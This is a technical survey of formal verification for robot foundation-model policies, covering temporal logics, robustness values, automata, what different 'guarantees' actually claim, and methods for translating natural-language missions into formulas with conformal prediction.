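# Formal verification and explicit operational constraints for foundation-model robot policies

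## Learned robot policies, formal specifications and kinds of guarantee

A robot foundation model is a large pretrained neural network that maps observations and an instruction in ordinary language to robot actions or plans. Developers train such models mostly on recordings of robots performing tasks, often with images and text from the web added, and a single network can then fold laundry, clear a table or search a house for an object. Formal verification, an older branch of computer science, uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a specification, a requirement on its behaviour written in a language with exact rules of interpretation. It becomes relevant to learned robot policies when a robot must respect an operational constraint, which is a requirement separate from its mission, such as a deadline, a forbidden area or an energy limit.

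A policy is the rule that chooses the robot's next action. In a foundation model, that rule consists of millions or billions of numerical weights fitted to data. Nobody wrote it by hand, and no line of it corresponds to "stay out of the bedroom", so a learned policy is hard to combine with a formal specification. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, observe that these models complete many tasks at high rates but have no formal guarantee of satisfying a constraint once deployed.

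### What the models take in and put out

Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Their developers start from a network already trained on images and text and adapt it to output low-level robot commands. A recent example is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*, it has about five billion parameters. Its inputs are up to four camera images, each with up to six earlier frames, the robot's joint positions and a text prompt. It outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future commands for the joints or the gripper. On a robot that accepts 50 commands a second, a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new chunk.

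The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that robots typically execute a chunk open-loop, meaning that new camera images do not change the commands already under way. For π0.7, each chunk produces 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of motion, so checking a constraint at every step requires checking it within the chunk.

Other foundation models output plans. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 breaks a task into steps, and a separate VLA model carries out the movement, as Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. A constraint can therefore apply to the planned steps or to the motion commands.

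For models that output actions, the form of the output determines which corrections are possible. Some policies choose from a small set of actions, including the three that Yüksel and Aksaray test, SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe, which steer a wheeled household robot in simulation. They share six navigation moves: 0.2 metres forward or back, and a turn of 30 or 6 degrees to either side. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every action, and the robot draws one at random from that distribution. If a move would break a constraint, a program can set its probability to zero and rescale the others so they sum to one.

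π0.7 works differently, by a method called flow matching. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, introduced it to VLA models, which until then had mostly produced actions as discrete tokens, the way a language model produces words. Training takes a recorded chunk A and a block of random noise ε of the same shape, and mixes them:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network v sees the mixture and the observation o and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, A − ε. (Black and colleagues print this difference with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own rule for generating actions.) To produce an action, the program starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and follows the predicted direction in ten small steps:

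A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o).

At τ = 1 the noise has become a chunk the robot can execute. π0.7 does the same in five steps.

The policy outputs a continuous action chunk, which is a single point in a space with 50 times as many dimensions as the robot has command channels. There is no list of discrete actions from which to remove an unwanted one, and the network supplies no simple formula for the chunk's probability. A correction has to change either the chunk itself or the path that leads to it. This remains true when generation starts from something other than noise. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from recently executed actions and still produces a continuous chunk.

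### A robot, an instruction and two constraints

Yüksel and Aksaray give the example of a robot told to "find the TV remote" that may also need to reach a charging station within 60 time steps because its battery is limited. Suppose it must also never enter the bedroom, a ban they impose in one of their experiments. The mission is to find the remote, and the operational constraints are to reach the charging station in time and stay out of the bedroom.

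The instruction doesn't include either constraint, so a policy that follows it well may break both. In one simulated house, Yüksel and Aksaray tested FLaRe on finding an alarm clock. There was one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom, and the unmodified policy drove straight into the bedroom. In a larger test, the mission was to find a laptop, and a separate constraint required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others. SPOC found the laptop in 81.5% of 200 runs, and PoliFormer and FLaRe found it in all of theirs, but none of the three satisfied the constraint in any run. This is expected, since the models weren't given the constraint, but it shows that task success is little evidence of constraint satisfaction.

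Putting the constraints in the prompt may well help, but it does not guarantee that the policy will obey them. Ai and colleagues train π0.7 to make recorded actions more probable given the observation and the prompt. The prompt therefore changes the probabilities of actions, but no term in the training objective makes a forbidden action impossible.

π0.7 offers an unusually clear view of this, because its prompt contains fields for the manner of execution. An operator can enter a speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and the words "Mistake: false". During training these fields described how long each recorded episode lasted and how well it went, so that at run time they steer the model towards behaviour resembling the fast, clean episodes. The speed field refers to the length of the whole episode, in bins of 500 steps. It has no way to express arrival at a particular place by a particular moment.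 "Mistake: false" is likewise a request. Ai and colleagues also note that a model will often ignore language in scenes where its training data always show the same behaviour; π0.7 does much better on this than its predecessors, which is an improvement in the odds.

A small chance of violating a constraint at each step can become a large chance over a whole mission. If a prompted policy had a 1% chance of entering the bedroom at each step, independently of the other steps, it would have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of entering at least once in 60 steps.

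### Linear temporal logic

Before a requirement can be checked by calculation, it must be written so that every possible run of the robot either meets it or does not. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, is the most common language for requirements about the order of events. Its basic parts are atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the robot is at the charger" that are true or false at any moment. A labelling function lists the propositions that hold in each state of the robot, so a run becomes a sequence of these lists.

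Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build the language from "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two operators about time. X φ, "next", holds at a position in the sequence if φ holds at the following one. φ₁ U φ₂, "until", holds if φ₂ becomes true now or later and φ₁ is true at every position before that. Two more operators follow from these:

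- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later position. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later position. It abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

The household constraints become

F charger ∧ G ¬bedroom.

This captures the forbidden room exactly but barely captures the deadline, since a robot that reaches the charger after a week also satisfies F charger. With one label per time step, a chain of sixty nested "next" operators could express the limit, but the formula would be unreadable. If the sequence gains an entry only when some label changes, one of the conventions Tumova and colleagues describe, even this chain cannot express the limit, because positions in the sequence no longer correspond to elapsed time.

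"Until" (U) expresses order. The formula ¬charger U remote forbids the robot from docking before it has found the remote. It does not require the robot to dock afterwards, which takes an additional F charger. The order of the symbols also matters. G ¬bedroom means that the robot is never in the bedroom, whereas ¬G bedroom means only that it is not always there, so a robot that goes in and out satisfies it. The two are easy to confuse. Tumova and colleagues print ¬G epoxy in a worked example, although they explain it as meaning that the robot should avoid the epoxy floor.

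### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic published in 2004, adds measured quantities and explicit time bounds. Its basic parts are inequalities of the form g(x) < d, where x is the robot's state, g computes a number from it and d is a threshold. "At the charger" might mean that the distance to the charger is below 0.5 metres. Each temporal operator carries an interval: F[a,b] φ requires φ at some moment between a and b steps from now, and G[a,b] φ requires it throughout that period. The example now reads

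F[0,60] charger ∧ G[0,T] ¬bedroom,

where T is the last step of the run. It would be a mistake to write 60 in both places, since the ban would then lapse at step 60 with the robot perhaps still searching for the remote. Operators can also nest. Yüksel and Aksaray require their robot to dock and stay docked with F[0,150] G[0,10] charger: at some point in the first 150 steps there must begin a period of ten steps spent at the charger. Settling that formula can take 160 steps, a number known as its horizon.

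STL also grades a run. The robustness value, written ρ, is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and its size is the margin. (At exactly zero, authors differ on whether the formula holds.) The definition works upwards from the inequalities:

- ρ(g(x) < d) at time t is d − g(x) at time t.
- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) is the smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂), and for "or" it is the larger.
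- ρ(G[a,b] φ) is the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the interval.
- ρ(F[a,b] φ) is the largest value of ρ(φ) in the interval.
- ρ(φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂) takes each moment t′ in the interval, finds the smaller of ρ(φ₂) at t′ and the lowest ρ(φ₁) from now until t′, and keeps the largest result.

In a version of the example small enough to fit in a table, the robot has 5 steps to reach the charger, and the run ends there. The distance to the bedroom is negative inside the room, so "bedroom" means a distance below zero. By the first two rules, the value of ¬bedroom is that distance.

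| Step | Distance to charger (m) | Value of "charger" (0.5 − distance) | Value of "¬bedroom" (distance to bedroom, m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The value of F[0,5] charger is the largest entry in its column, 0.2, and the value of G[0,5] ¬bedroom is the smallest entry in its column, 0.4. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, so the run satisfies the formula with a robustness value of 0.2 metres. If the deadline were step 3, the largest charger entry up to then would be −0.1, and the same run would fail by 0.1 metres. A route that went 0.3 metres into a corner of the bedroom would score −0.3, however well the robot docked.

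The number measures margin in space, so a robot that docks with fifty steps to spare can score the same as one that docks at the last moment. A separate notion, temporal robustness, covers delays. Because "and" compares the values of its parts directly, the value of a formula that combines metres with percentages of battery charge depends on how its author scaled them.

### Automata, and why deadlines differ from invariants

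A program that monitors or plans for an LTL formula usually works with an automaton, a machine whose current state records everything about the past that still matters to the formula. Three states are enough for F charger ∧ G ¬bedroom. The machine starts in "not yet charged". A label containing "charger" moves it to "charged", where it stays unless a later label contains "bedroom". A label containing "bedroom" moves it from either state to "failed", which it never leaves.

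An algorithm can translate any LTL formula in this way. It generally produces a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite sequences and accepts those that can take it through a designated accepting state infinitely often. In the example, "charged" is the accepting state. Standing orders such as "keep visiting both offices" need an automaton that reads infinite sequences, because no finite run completes them. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, although Tumova and colleagues report that in practice it is usually much smaller. An ordinary finite automaton is enough for formulas that a finite run can fulfil once and for all, such as F charger alone. If there is a deadline, the automaton must also count steps. With one label per step, the state "not yet charged" splits into about sixty copies, one for each step that remains.

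"Never enter the bedroom" is an invariant, a requirement that must hold at every moment. A single moment is enough to reveal a violation. If a program can predict where the next action will take the robot, it can tell whether that action breaks the rule, and many safety filters, components that check and replace proposed actions, rely on exactly this. (For a robot with momentum, one step of warning may come too late to stop.)

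Such a local test does not work for deadlines. Suppose a robot must reach its charger by step 60 and is still five metres away at step 40. It moves at most 0.2 metres per step, so it can cover no more than four metres in the remaining twenty steps. The robot can no longer meet the deadline, but a check of the next state would not flag a violation until step 60. Ordered tasks also depend on the robot's history. Under ¬charger U remote, the robot may dock only if it has already found the remote, so two robots in the same spot may face different rules. Yüksel and Aksaray handle this by adding a record of progress to the robot's physical state, which serves the same purpose as the automaton for LTL.

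### Temporal-logic planning before learned policies

Roboticists used these tools for planning long before foundation models existed. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces them to software engineering, where researchers developed methods for proving programs correct and for synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from its specification. Fainekos and colleagues (2005) and Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2009) helped bring these ideas to robots.

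In the standard procedure, the planner makes a map by dividing the floor plan into cells, labeling each cell with its propositions and recording which cells the robot can move between. It then combines the map with the automaton for the formula. Each state of the combined graph pairs a cell with an automaton state, which records how much of the task the robot has done. A house of 40 cells and the three-state automaton above give at most 120 pairs. An ordinary graph search looks for a path to a cycle that contains an accepting state, and the robot follows the path and then repeats the cycle. The search finds such a route if one exists, and otherwise shows that no sequence of moves on this map can satisfy the formula.

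Planners for STL more often used optimisation. Raman and colleagues (2014) encoded a formula as constraints on a trajectory, with binary variables that mark, for instance, when an "eventually" becomes true. If the robot's dynamics and the regions have a simple enough mathematical form, a solver can find the best trajectory, but the number of variables grows with the length of the trajectory and the complexity of the formula.

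All of this assumes that the map is right, that each cell carries the correct labels, and that the robot goes where the plan sends it. These assumptions were never quite true of real robots. Tumova and colleagues discuss noisy sensors, ocean currents and physical contact as cases where the assumptions fail, and researchers had been adding probabilities and worst-case disturbances to the models for years. Still, in the classical setting the planner built the controller from the specification, and the controller's correctness followed from how it was built.

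Neural network policies reversed that order. The policy is learned from data, and someone who did not build the network writes the specification afterwards. The network takes camera images as input, and no one can write down which combinations of pixels mean "the bedroom door is ahead" in the way one can mark a cell on a map. Model checking, the classical method for verifying a finished system, explores every possible execution of a discrete model, and a discrete model of a large network acting on images would be far too big to explore. Manganaris and colleagues add that learned policies generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data and can fail on inputs that an adversary has altered slightly, so good behaviour on one set of images is weak evidence of good behaviour on the next. However, learned policies work in places the old planners could not handle at all. A foundation model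 can look for the remote without being given its location, whereas a graph search needs that location or at least a symbol for the remote.

### Four claims that go by the name of guarantee

Research on constraining these policies uses "guarantee" for claims of quite different strength. Manganaris and colleagues also follow an older convention in which a "guarantee" is a type of formula, such as F charger. It helps to ask what observation would show each claim to be false.

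The strongest guarantee is a proof under a model of the robot. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that their method, which removes any action that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, always produces a run that satisfies the STL formula, under two assumptions. The first is that the robot moves exactly as the dynamics model predicts when it computes the next state from the present state and action. The second is that a backup policy, designed only to satisfy the constraint, can do so from the starting position. If a satisfying continuation exists at the start, and the method permits only actions after which one still exists, then one exists at every later step until the formula is fulfilled. A run that met both assumptions and still violated the formula would reveal an error in the proof. A wheel slipping on a rug would not, because it breaks the first assumption, but the theorem would then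 no longer guarantee that the robot meets its deadline. Some proofs state how much error they tolerate. Tumova and colleagues describe a calculation that finds the largest disturbance under which an underwater vehicle can still satisfy its formula, and an operator can compare this limit with the day's currents.

A probabilistic certificate over inputs concerns the network itself. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the output is unsafe when the inputs follow a given distribution over a given set. The limit comes from analysing the network, sometimes with network verifiers, which are programs that bound a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs at once. For example, a certificate might guarantee that, with the robot's position and the lighting spread evenly over stated ranges in the hallway, the policy commands a move into the bedroom for at most one input in a thousand. One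 bad image would not refute this certificate, because it allows for some, but showing that two inputs in a thousand are bad would. The certificate does not cover lighting outside the stated range, and it applies to only one decision at a time. Over 60 decisions the permitted risk can reach 6%, and even that figure assumes that the robot's inputs follow the certificate's distribution at every step.

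Statistical bounds come from trials. If a policy completes n independent runs without a violation, then with 95% confidence its true violation rate is below roughly 3/n. Yüksel and Aksaray ran each configuration of their method 200 times and saw no violations, which would support a bound of about 1.5% without relying on their proof. Conformal prediction, a technique for calibrating a model's confidence on held-out examples, also gives statistical guarantees. All such guarantees assume that future runs resemble the sampled ones. The 200 runs took place in one simulated house with one instruction, so the bound does not cover other houses. Repeated failures in the same house would contradict it, although one in twenty 95% bounds may be wrong by chance.

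The weakest claim is a measured rate, the share of test runs in which something went well. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents Google DeepMind's model of that name as the company's most capable VLA model. Combined with a planning model, it sorted car parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96%. The company did not disclose the number of trials or the duration of the task, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The number of trials matters because 24 successes in 25 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, while 960 in 1,000 would narrow the range to between 95% and 97%. A measured rate reports only what happened in the tests, so it is false only if someone miscounted. It also depends on the testers' definition of success. The 96% refers to parts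 that ended up in the right container, and a robot could reach that figure while breaking a rule about where its arm may go on every run.

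## Translating a natural-language mission into a formula

A proof that a robot satisfies a formula is of little use if the formula doesn't match the intended mission. Writing temporal logic takes training that most robot users don't have, so researchers build translators that turn ordinary instructions into formulas. Nearly all recent translators use a language model at some stage.

### From a sentence to symbols and back

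Take the instruction "Keep off the charger until you've found the remote, then dock, and stay out of the bedroom." The translator starts by finding the phrases that name facts the robot can check. There are four such phrases here but only three facts, because "the charger" and "dock" concern the same one. It replaces each phrase with a numbered symbol, a step called lifting:

"Keep off prop1 until prop2, then prop1, and stay out of prop3."

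What remains is a sentence about order in time, which looks much the same for a house as for a warehouse. A model that has learned to translate "until" in one setting can therefore reuse it in another. The translator turns the lifted sentence into a formula and puts the names back:

(¬charger U remote) ∧ F charger ∧ G ¬bedroom.

A parser can then check the syntax, such as whether every operator has the right number of arguments and every bracket closes. Meaning is harder to check. If someone has written a reference formula, a program can decide whether the two formulas accept the same runs, even if they are written differently. Many benchmarks score translators this way, but a robot at work has no reference formula to compare with.

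Suppose the translator loses the "until" and produces

F remote ∧ F charger ∧ G ¬bedroom.

The formula is syntactically correct, but a robot can satisfy it by docking immediately and looking for the remote afterwards. A planner will find a plan for the formula and a verifier will confirm that plan, so no later step reveals the mistake.

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *ConformalNL2LTL*, that misplaced brackets caused most of their language models' mistakes. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model wrote F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument, where it should have written F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument). The faulty version requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. If the robot starts elsewhere, a planner will report that the task is impossible, and someone will investigate. The lost "until" is more dangerous because the planner can still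 find an easy plan and won't report a problem.

### Forcing the grammar

A language model writing a formula chooses each token from tens of thousands, nearly all of which would make the formula invalid. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) removes the invalid choices.

The GraFT system does the lifting with BERT, a small model that labels words instead of generating text. Each word gets a 0 if it belongs to no fact, or the number of the fact it belongs to. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", both "asset" and "it" get the number 2. Because BERT only attaches labels, it cannot alter the sentence. Larger generative models, asked to rewrite a sentence with placeholders, sometimes change its wording. In one example, GPT-4o dropped "eventually", which changes the formula.

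A second model, T5, then writes the formula. Before each token, a parser works out which tokens the grammar allows next, which is never more than 20. The program sets the score z of every other token to minus infinity, so the probability of an allowed token v becomes

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), summed over the allowed tokens u,

and the probability of any other token is zero. This is the same operation as deleting a forbidden move from a robot's list of six and rescaling the rest. English and colleagues apply it during training as well. The correct token then competes with fewer rivals, so the training loss, −log p(correct token), can only fall or stay the same, and no update goes into learning to avoid tokens that the grammar already excludes.

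With 2,000 training examples, GraFT translated between 99.1% and 99.9% of test sentences correctly on three standard datasets. Those datasets are narrow, however. Cleanup World, for example, has 2,130 sentences but only 39 distinct formulas. When English and colleagues trained on two datasets and tested on the third, accuracy fell to 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which one they left out. GraFT still beat the earlier system in the comparison. All the wrong formulas were grammatical. The mask does not prevent the model from losing an "until", since each token of F remote ∧ F charger is allowed in its position.

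### Answering fixed questions

Schön, Banse and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) dropped text generation altogether in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. They start from LAYA, a classifier with 421 million parameters that takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and outputs a probability for each answer. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough: is there a place to visit, which one, is there a place to avoid, and which one? A fixed program turns the answers into F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2, and it produces a well-formed formula whatever the answers are.

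An expert writes the catalogue of questions for a particular robot. The "one-pass" version of the translator has a separate small output network for each question, so it answers them all after reading the instruction once. It can only express combinations of patterns in the catalogue. A slower version handles nested instructions by building the formula from the outside in, reading the instruction once per level. Given "Whenever you're in the kitchen, stay out of the bedroom until you've found the remote", it would choose G, then →, then "kitchen" and U, then ¬ and "remote", then "bedroom", which produces G(kitchen → (¬bedroom U remote)).

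Schön and colleagues compared the two versions using language models small enough to run on a robot, all fine-tuned on the same data. The table shows results for the strongest of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and, for reference, one large cloud model. Time and energy are per instruction on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

| Benchmark | Fixed questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Claude Opus 5.5 (cloud) | Cost, fixed questions | Cost, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
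|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries and photographs (one pass) | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.0% | 0.87 s, 5.2 J | 2.24 s, 15.3 J |
| Formula shapes absent from training (level by level) | 66.3% | 52.2% | 74.0% | 7.47 s, 54.8 J | 1.90 s, 12.9 J |
| Commands for a mine rover (one pass) | 95.4% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 1.31 s, 9.1 J | 6.37 s, 44.2 J |

The one-pass translator uses much less energy than the language model and is at least about as accurate. The level-by-level translator is 14 points more accurate than the language model but uses about four times as much energy. The mine rover's possible missions and the catalogue come from the same eleven families of patterns, so the rover result only shows what a translator can do when its designers know in advance everything a user might ask for.

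Results were less encouraging on the delivery benchmark, where the translator failed on a fifth of the instructions. The catalogue's questions can express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, and nearly all the failures occurred because the model picked a wrong answer. Even the cloud model got one formula in eleven wrong, so it would help to know which formulas to doubt.

### Conformal prediction

A language model that reports 90% confidence may be right far less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any such score, however poorly calibrated, into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate.

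Conformal prediction needs calibration examples, which are instructions with known correct translations that the model did not train on. For each example, a program computes a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the model gave the correct answer little support. If there are 99 calibration examples and the user accepts a 10% error level, the program takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. For a new instruction, it keeps every candidate answer whose score is at or below that threshold.

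The reason this works is a matter of counting. The correct answer to the new instruction also has a score, although nobody knows yet which answer it is. Together with the calibration scores that makes 100. If the new instruction is the same kind of thing as the old ones, its score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It falls at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks among the lowest 90, and the chance of that is 90 in 100. (Ties can only raise it.) In general, with n examples and error level α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

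k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight examples and α = 0.1, k would be 9, and there is no ninth score. The only safe set is then the set of all answers.

Even a poor model's sets contain the correct answer 90% of the time, but they are large. The 90% is an average over possible instructions and calibration collections. With one particular collection of 99, the true rate may be a few points higher or lower, and it may be much lower for difficult instructions than for easy ones.

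### Asking for help while building the formula

ConformalNL2LTL, a system by Sundarsingh and colleagues, builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step it prompts GPT-4o ten times with the instruction and the formula so far, requesting the next operator or proposition. It uses the share of valid replies that name a symbol as the model's confidence in that symbol. Replies that differ only in wording, such as "box" and "package", count as the same symbol.

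The counting argument would fail if each step of a translation were a separate example, because the steps depend on each other. Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore treat a whole instruction as one example and score it by its worst step. The score is one minus the lowest share that the correct symbol received at any step from either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek v3.

Say the 90th smallest of 99 such scores is 0.7. For a new instruction, the program then keeps every symbol with a share of at least 0.3. If GPT-4o answers U six times and ∧ four times, the program keeps both and asks DeepSeek the same question. If DeepSeek answers U nine times and ∧ once, only U is in both sets, and the translation continues with U. If two or more symbols remained, the program would ask the user to choose. If none remained, or the user saw that the correct one was missing, the translation would stop and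 count as a failure.

If the set contains the correct symbol at every step, the final formula is correct, because either the set contains only that symbol or the user picks it. The threshold ensures that this condition holds for at least the chosen share of instructions. The second model does not weaken this guarantee, because the score already takes the worse of the two.

Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated on 200 instructions, translated 20 others, and repeated this ten times. For targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the success rates were 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. At the 99% target, the system had to ask the user at least one question for 4% of formulas, compared with 36.5% without the second model. Taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer at every step, without help, had a success rate of 87.4% on a similar set of tasks. These results are consistent with the theorem, though about 200 translations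 per target are too few to tell 99% from 98%.

The guarantee assumes that new instructions are drawn at random from the same source as the calibration ones. New kinds of task break this assumption. After calibrating on deliveries and photographs, Sundarsingh and colleagues tested instructions about relaying messages, greeting people and exploring. Success fell to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% against the same three targets. Requests for help hardly rose, to at most 6% of formulas, so an operator would have had little sign that the guaranteed rate no longer held. A new user who uses words differently can have the same effect. An update to the language model presumably can too, since the calibration scores would come from the old version.

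The proof also assumes that the user picks the correct option when asked. The options are pieces of a partly built formula, such as U or ∧, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of the logic, which the translator was meant to make unnecessary.

### Withholding doubtful formulas

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the translator unchanged and adds a step after it that either passes the formula on or withholds it. This step works with any translator because it needs only the instruction and the finished formulas.

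Their suspicion score averages two numbers. For one, a language model translates the formula back into English and another model judges how well the result agrees with the original instruction. For the other, the translator runs five times, and the program measures how many of the five formulas are equivalent. The program then sets the highest threshold for which

(accepted wrong formulas + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

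on n calibration examples. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, it can accept at most nine wrong formulas.

SCP-NL2TL bounds the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong, counting all instructions, including those withheld. It does not bound the error rate among accepted formulas, which can be higher. When GPT-5.2 translated instructions into STL, 42% to 55% of its formulas were wrong, depending on difficulty, and the method accepted 34.7% of instructions with the bound set at 10%. If the probability reached that bound, 10 of every 34.7 accepted formulas, or about 29%, would be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold. ConformalNL2LTL instead guarantees that most instructions end in a correct formula, with help where needed. A program that withheld every formula would satisfy SCP-NL2TL's guarantee. On LTL, where GPT-5.2 made errors in 50% to 65% of cases, the method did withhold every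 formula at the 10% bound. The method is far more useful with a better translator. For SpaTiaL, a temporal logic with geometric relations, it accepted 88.9% of the formulas from a fine-tuned model with an error rate near 15%.

Wang and colleagues handle unfamiliar instructions with a separate filter that rejects any instruction too far from a set of known ones. They calibrated on STL instructions of one difficulty level and tested on another, in all six mismatched combinations. Without the filter, four of the six exceeded the 10% budget, the worst at 15.1%. With the filter, only the worst combination exceeded it, still at 15.1%. Not all of the excess came from the mismatch, since two of the three matched combinations also averaged above 10% in this experiment.

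### When the symbols must refer to something

All the accuracy figures so far concern the formula as text. A robot must also match each symbol to a condition in its own world, which is called grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests this, with sentences about a warehouse, a rescue operation and traffic lights. In the warehouse, a translator must map "the long chair" to the robot's symbol `bench` and a "glass for alcoholic beverage" to `wine_glass`.

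When the symbols were already in place, the best translator got every formula right in all three settings. Grounding was less accurate, and the small GPT models of the time linked every symbol correctly in at most 68.6% of rescue sentences, 51.4% of traffic sentences and 13.0% of warehouse sentences. The best combination scored 54.4%, 60.1% and 46.2% respectively on the full task of turning a sentence into a grounded formula.

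Even these totals may be too generous. They almost exactly match the results of a weaker test, which a wrong formula can pass because it checks only whether the formula accepts one sample run it should accept and rejects one it should reject. It is hard to see how 46.2% of warehouse formulas could be correct if at most 13.0% had all their symbols right. Present-day models would surely do better at matching chairs to benches, but the benchmark mainly shows that, with any model, a perfect score on lifted sentences does not guarantee that the robot goes to the right object.

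### Vague and ambiguous instructions

Some instructions have no single correct translation. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark data that appear more than once with conflicting reference formulas. In the data of Sundarsingh and colleagues, one instruction tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass to an office. This could mean that the delivery is a separate task the robot can do at any time, or that it must follow the visit to the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the separate task and marked the other reading wrong.

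*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) prompts the user to resolve vagueness, where a detail is missing ("soon", "high speed"), and ambiguity, where the words allow two or more readings. In its worked example, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ should decrease for the next 30 seconds. A fine-tuned model detects that an amount is missing, and the user supplies 0.5. A second detector then looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, the system generates several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares them to find where they differ. In this case, it prompts the user to specify when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they start the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2.

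The questions are good ones. The final formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5),

and it is wrong. Both intervals count from the start of the run. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula requires x₂ to be low from second 0 to second 30, a window that closed 70 seconds earlier. Moving the second requirement inside the first,

G[10,150](x₁ > 0.2 → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)),

ties the window to the crossing, although it opens a new window at every moment x₁ is above 0.2 and not just the first. Either way, a decrease of 0.5 has turned into a value below 0.5. The user answered both questions clearly, and the translator still misplaced the deadline.

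The method helps on average. Fang and colleagues measured how often the generated formula and the reference gave the same verdict on sample signals. Agreement rose from 70.3% with the best earlier system to 82.7% on one dataset, and from 73.6% to 84.9% on another. The first dataset required 3.7 rounds of questions per requirement. Graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of STL answered the questions. Even so, when two of them clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched only 87.2% of the time.

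### Whether the formula is what the person meant

However good translation becomes, no proof can show that a formula matches what a person had in mind. A proof relates one formal object to another, such as a formula to a model of the robot or to a second formula, and a person's intention is not a formal object. Every accuracy figure above measures agreement with a reference that some person wrote, and ConformalNL2LTL's guarantee likewise covers only agreement with whoever labelled the calibration data.

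The objection seems logically correct to me, but it matters less than it first appears to. Nobody can prove that a human colleague has understood an instruction either, and people manage by checking. In practice, the value of a check depends on how many mismatches it catches and how much effort it requires from the user.

The check that takes the least effort is translating the formula back into language. The version without "until" would come back as "find the remote at some point, go to the charger at some point, and never enter the bedroom". The order is missing, which a hurried reader may overlook. The translation is fairly reliable. Annotators in Fang and colleagues' study judged that GPT-4o kept the meaning of 95.2% of formulas. Automating the comparison works less well. Given one wrong and one correct STL translation, Wang and colleagues' back-translation score ranked the wrong one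 as more suspicious only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On SpaTiaL, the figure was 87%.

Example trajectories make the difference easier to see. Given two candidate formulas, a program can search for a run that satisfies one and violates the other. For the lost "until", the robot in such a run docks at step 5 and finds the remote at step 20, and someone who knows no logic can judge whether that would be acceptable. English and colleagues supply a satisfying and a violating run with each formula in their benchmark and suggest using such runs as feedback to the translator. However, many wrong formulas also classify both runs correctly, and searching for a run that separates the candidates only works if their meanings differ. In Wang and colleagues' STL tests, 37.5% of translations were wrong even when the repeated attempts agreed.

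User confirmation is the strongest reply, since the person who gave the instruction is the only authority on what it meant. But it depends on that person understanding the question. Fang and colleagues gave three computer science students basic training in STL and asked them to pick out ambiguous requirements. The students judged about 72% correctly, compared with over 90% for the team's trained detector. People who cannot see that a sentence has two readings are unlikely to object when the formula captures only one of them. Showing users a run that the formula allows and asking whether it is acceptable looks like a more promising form of confirmation, but the experiments so far relied mostly on people who could already read the formulas.

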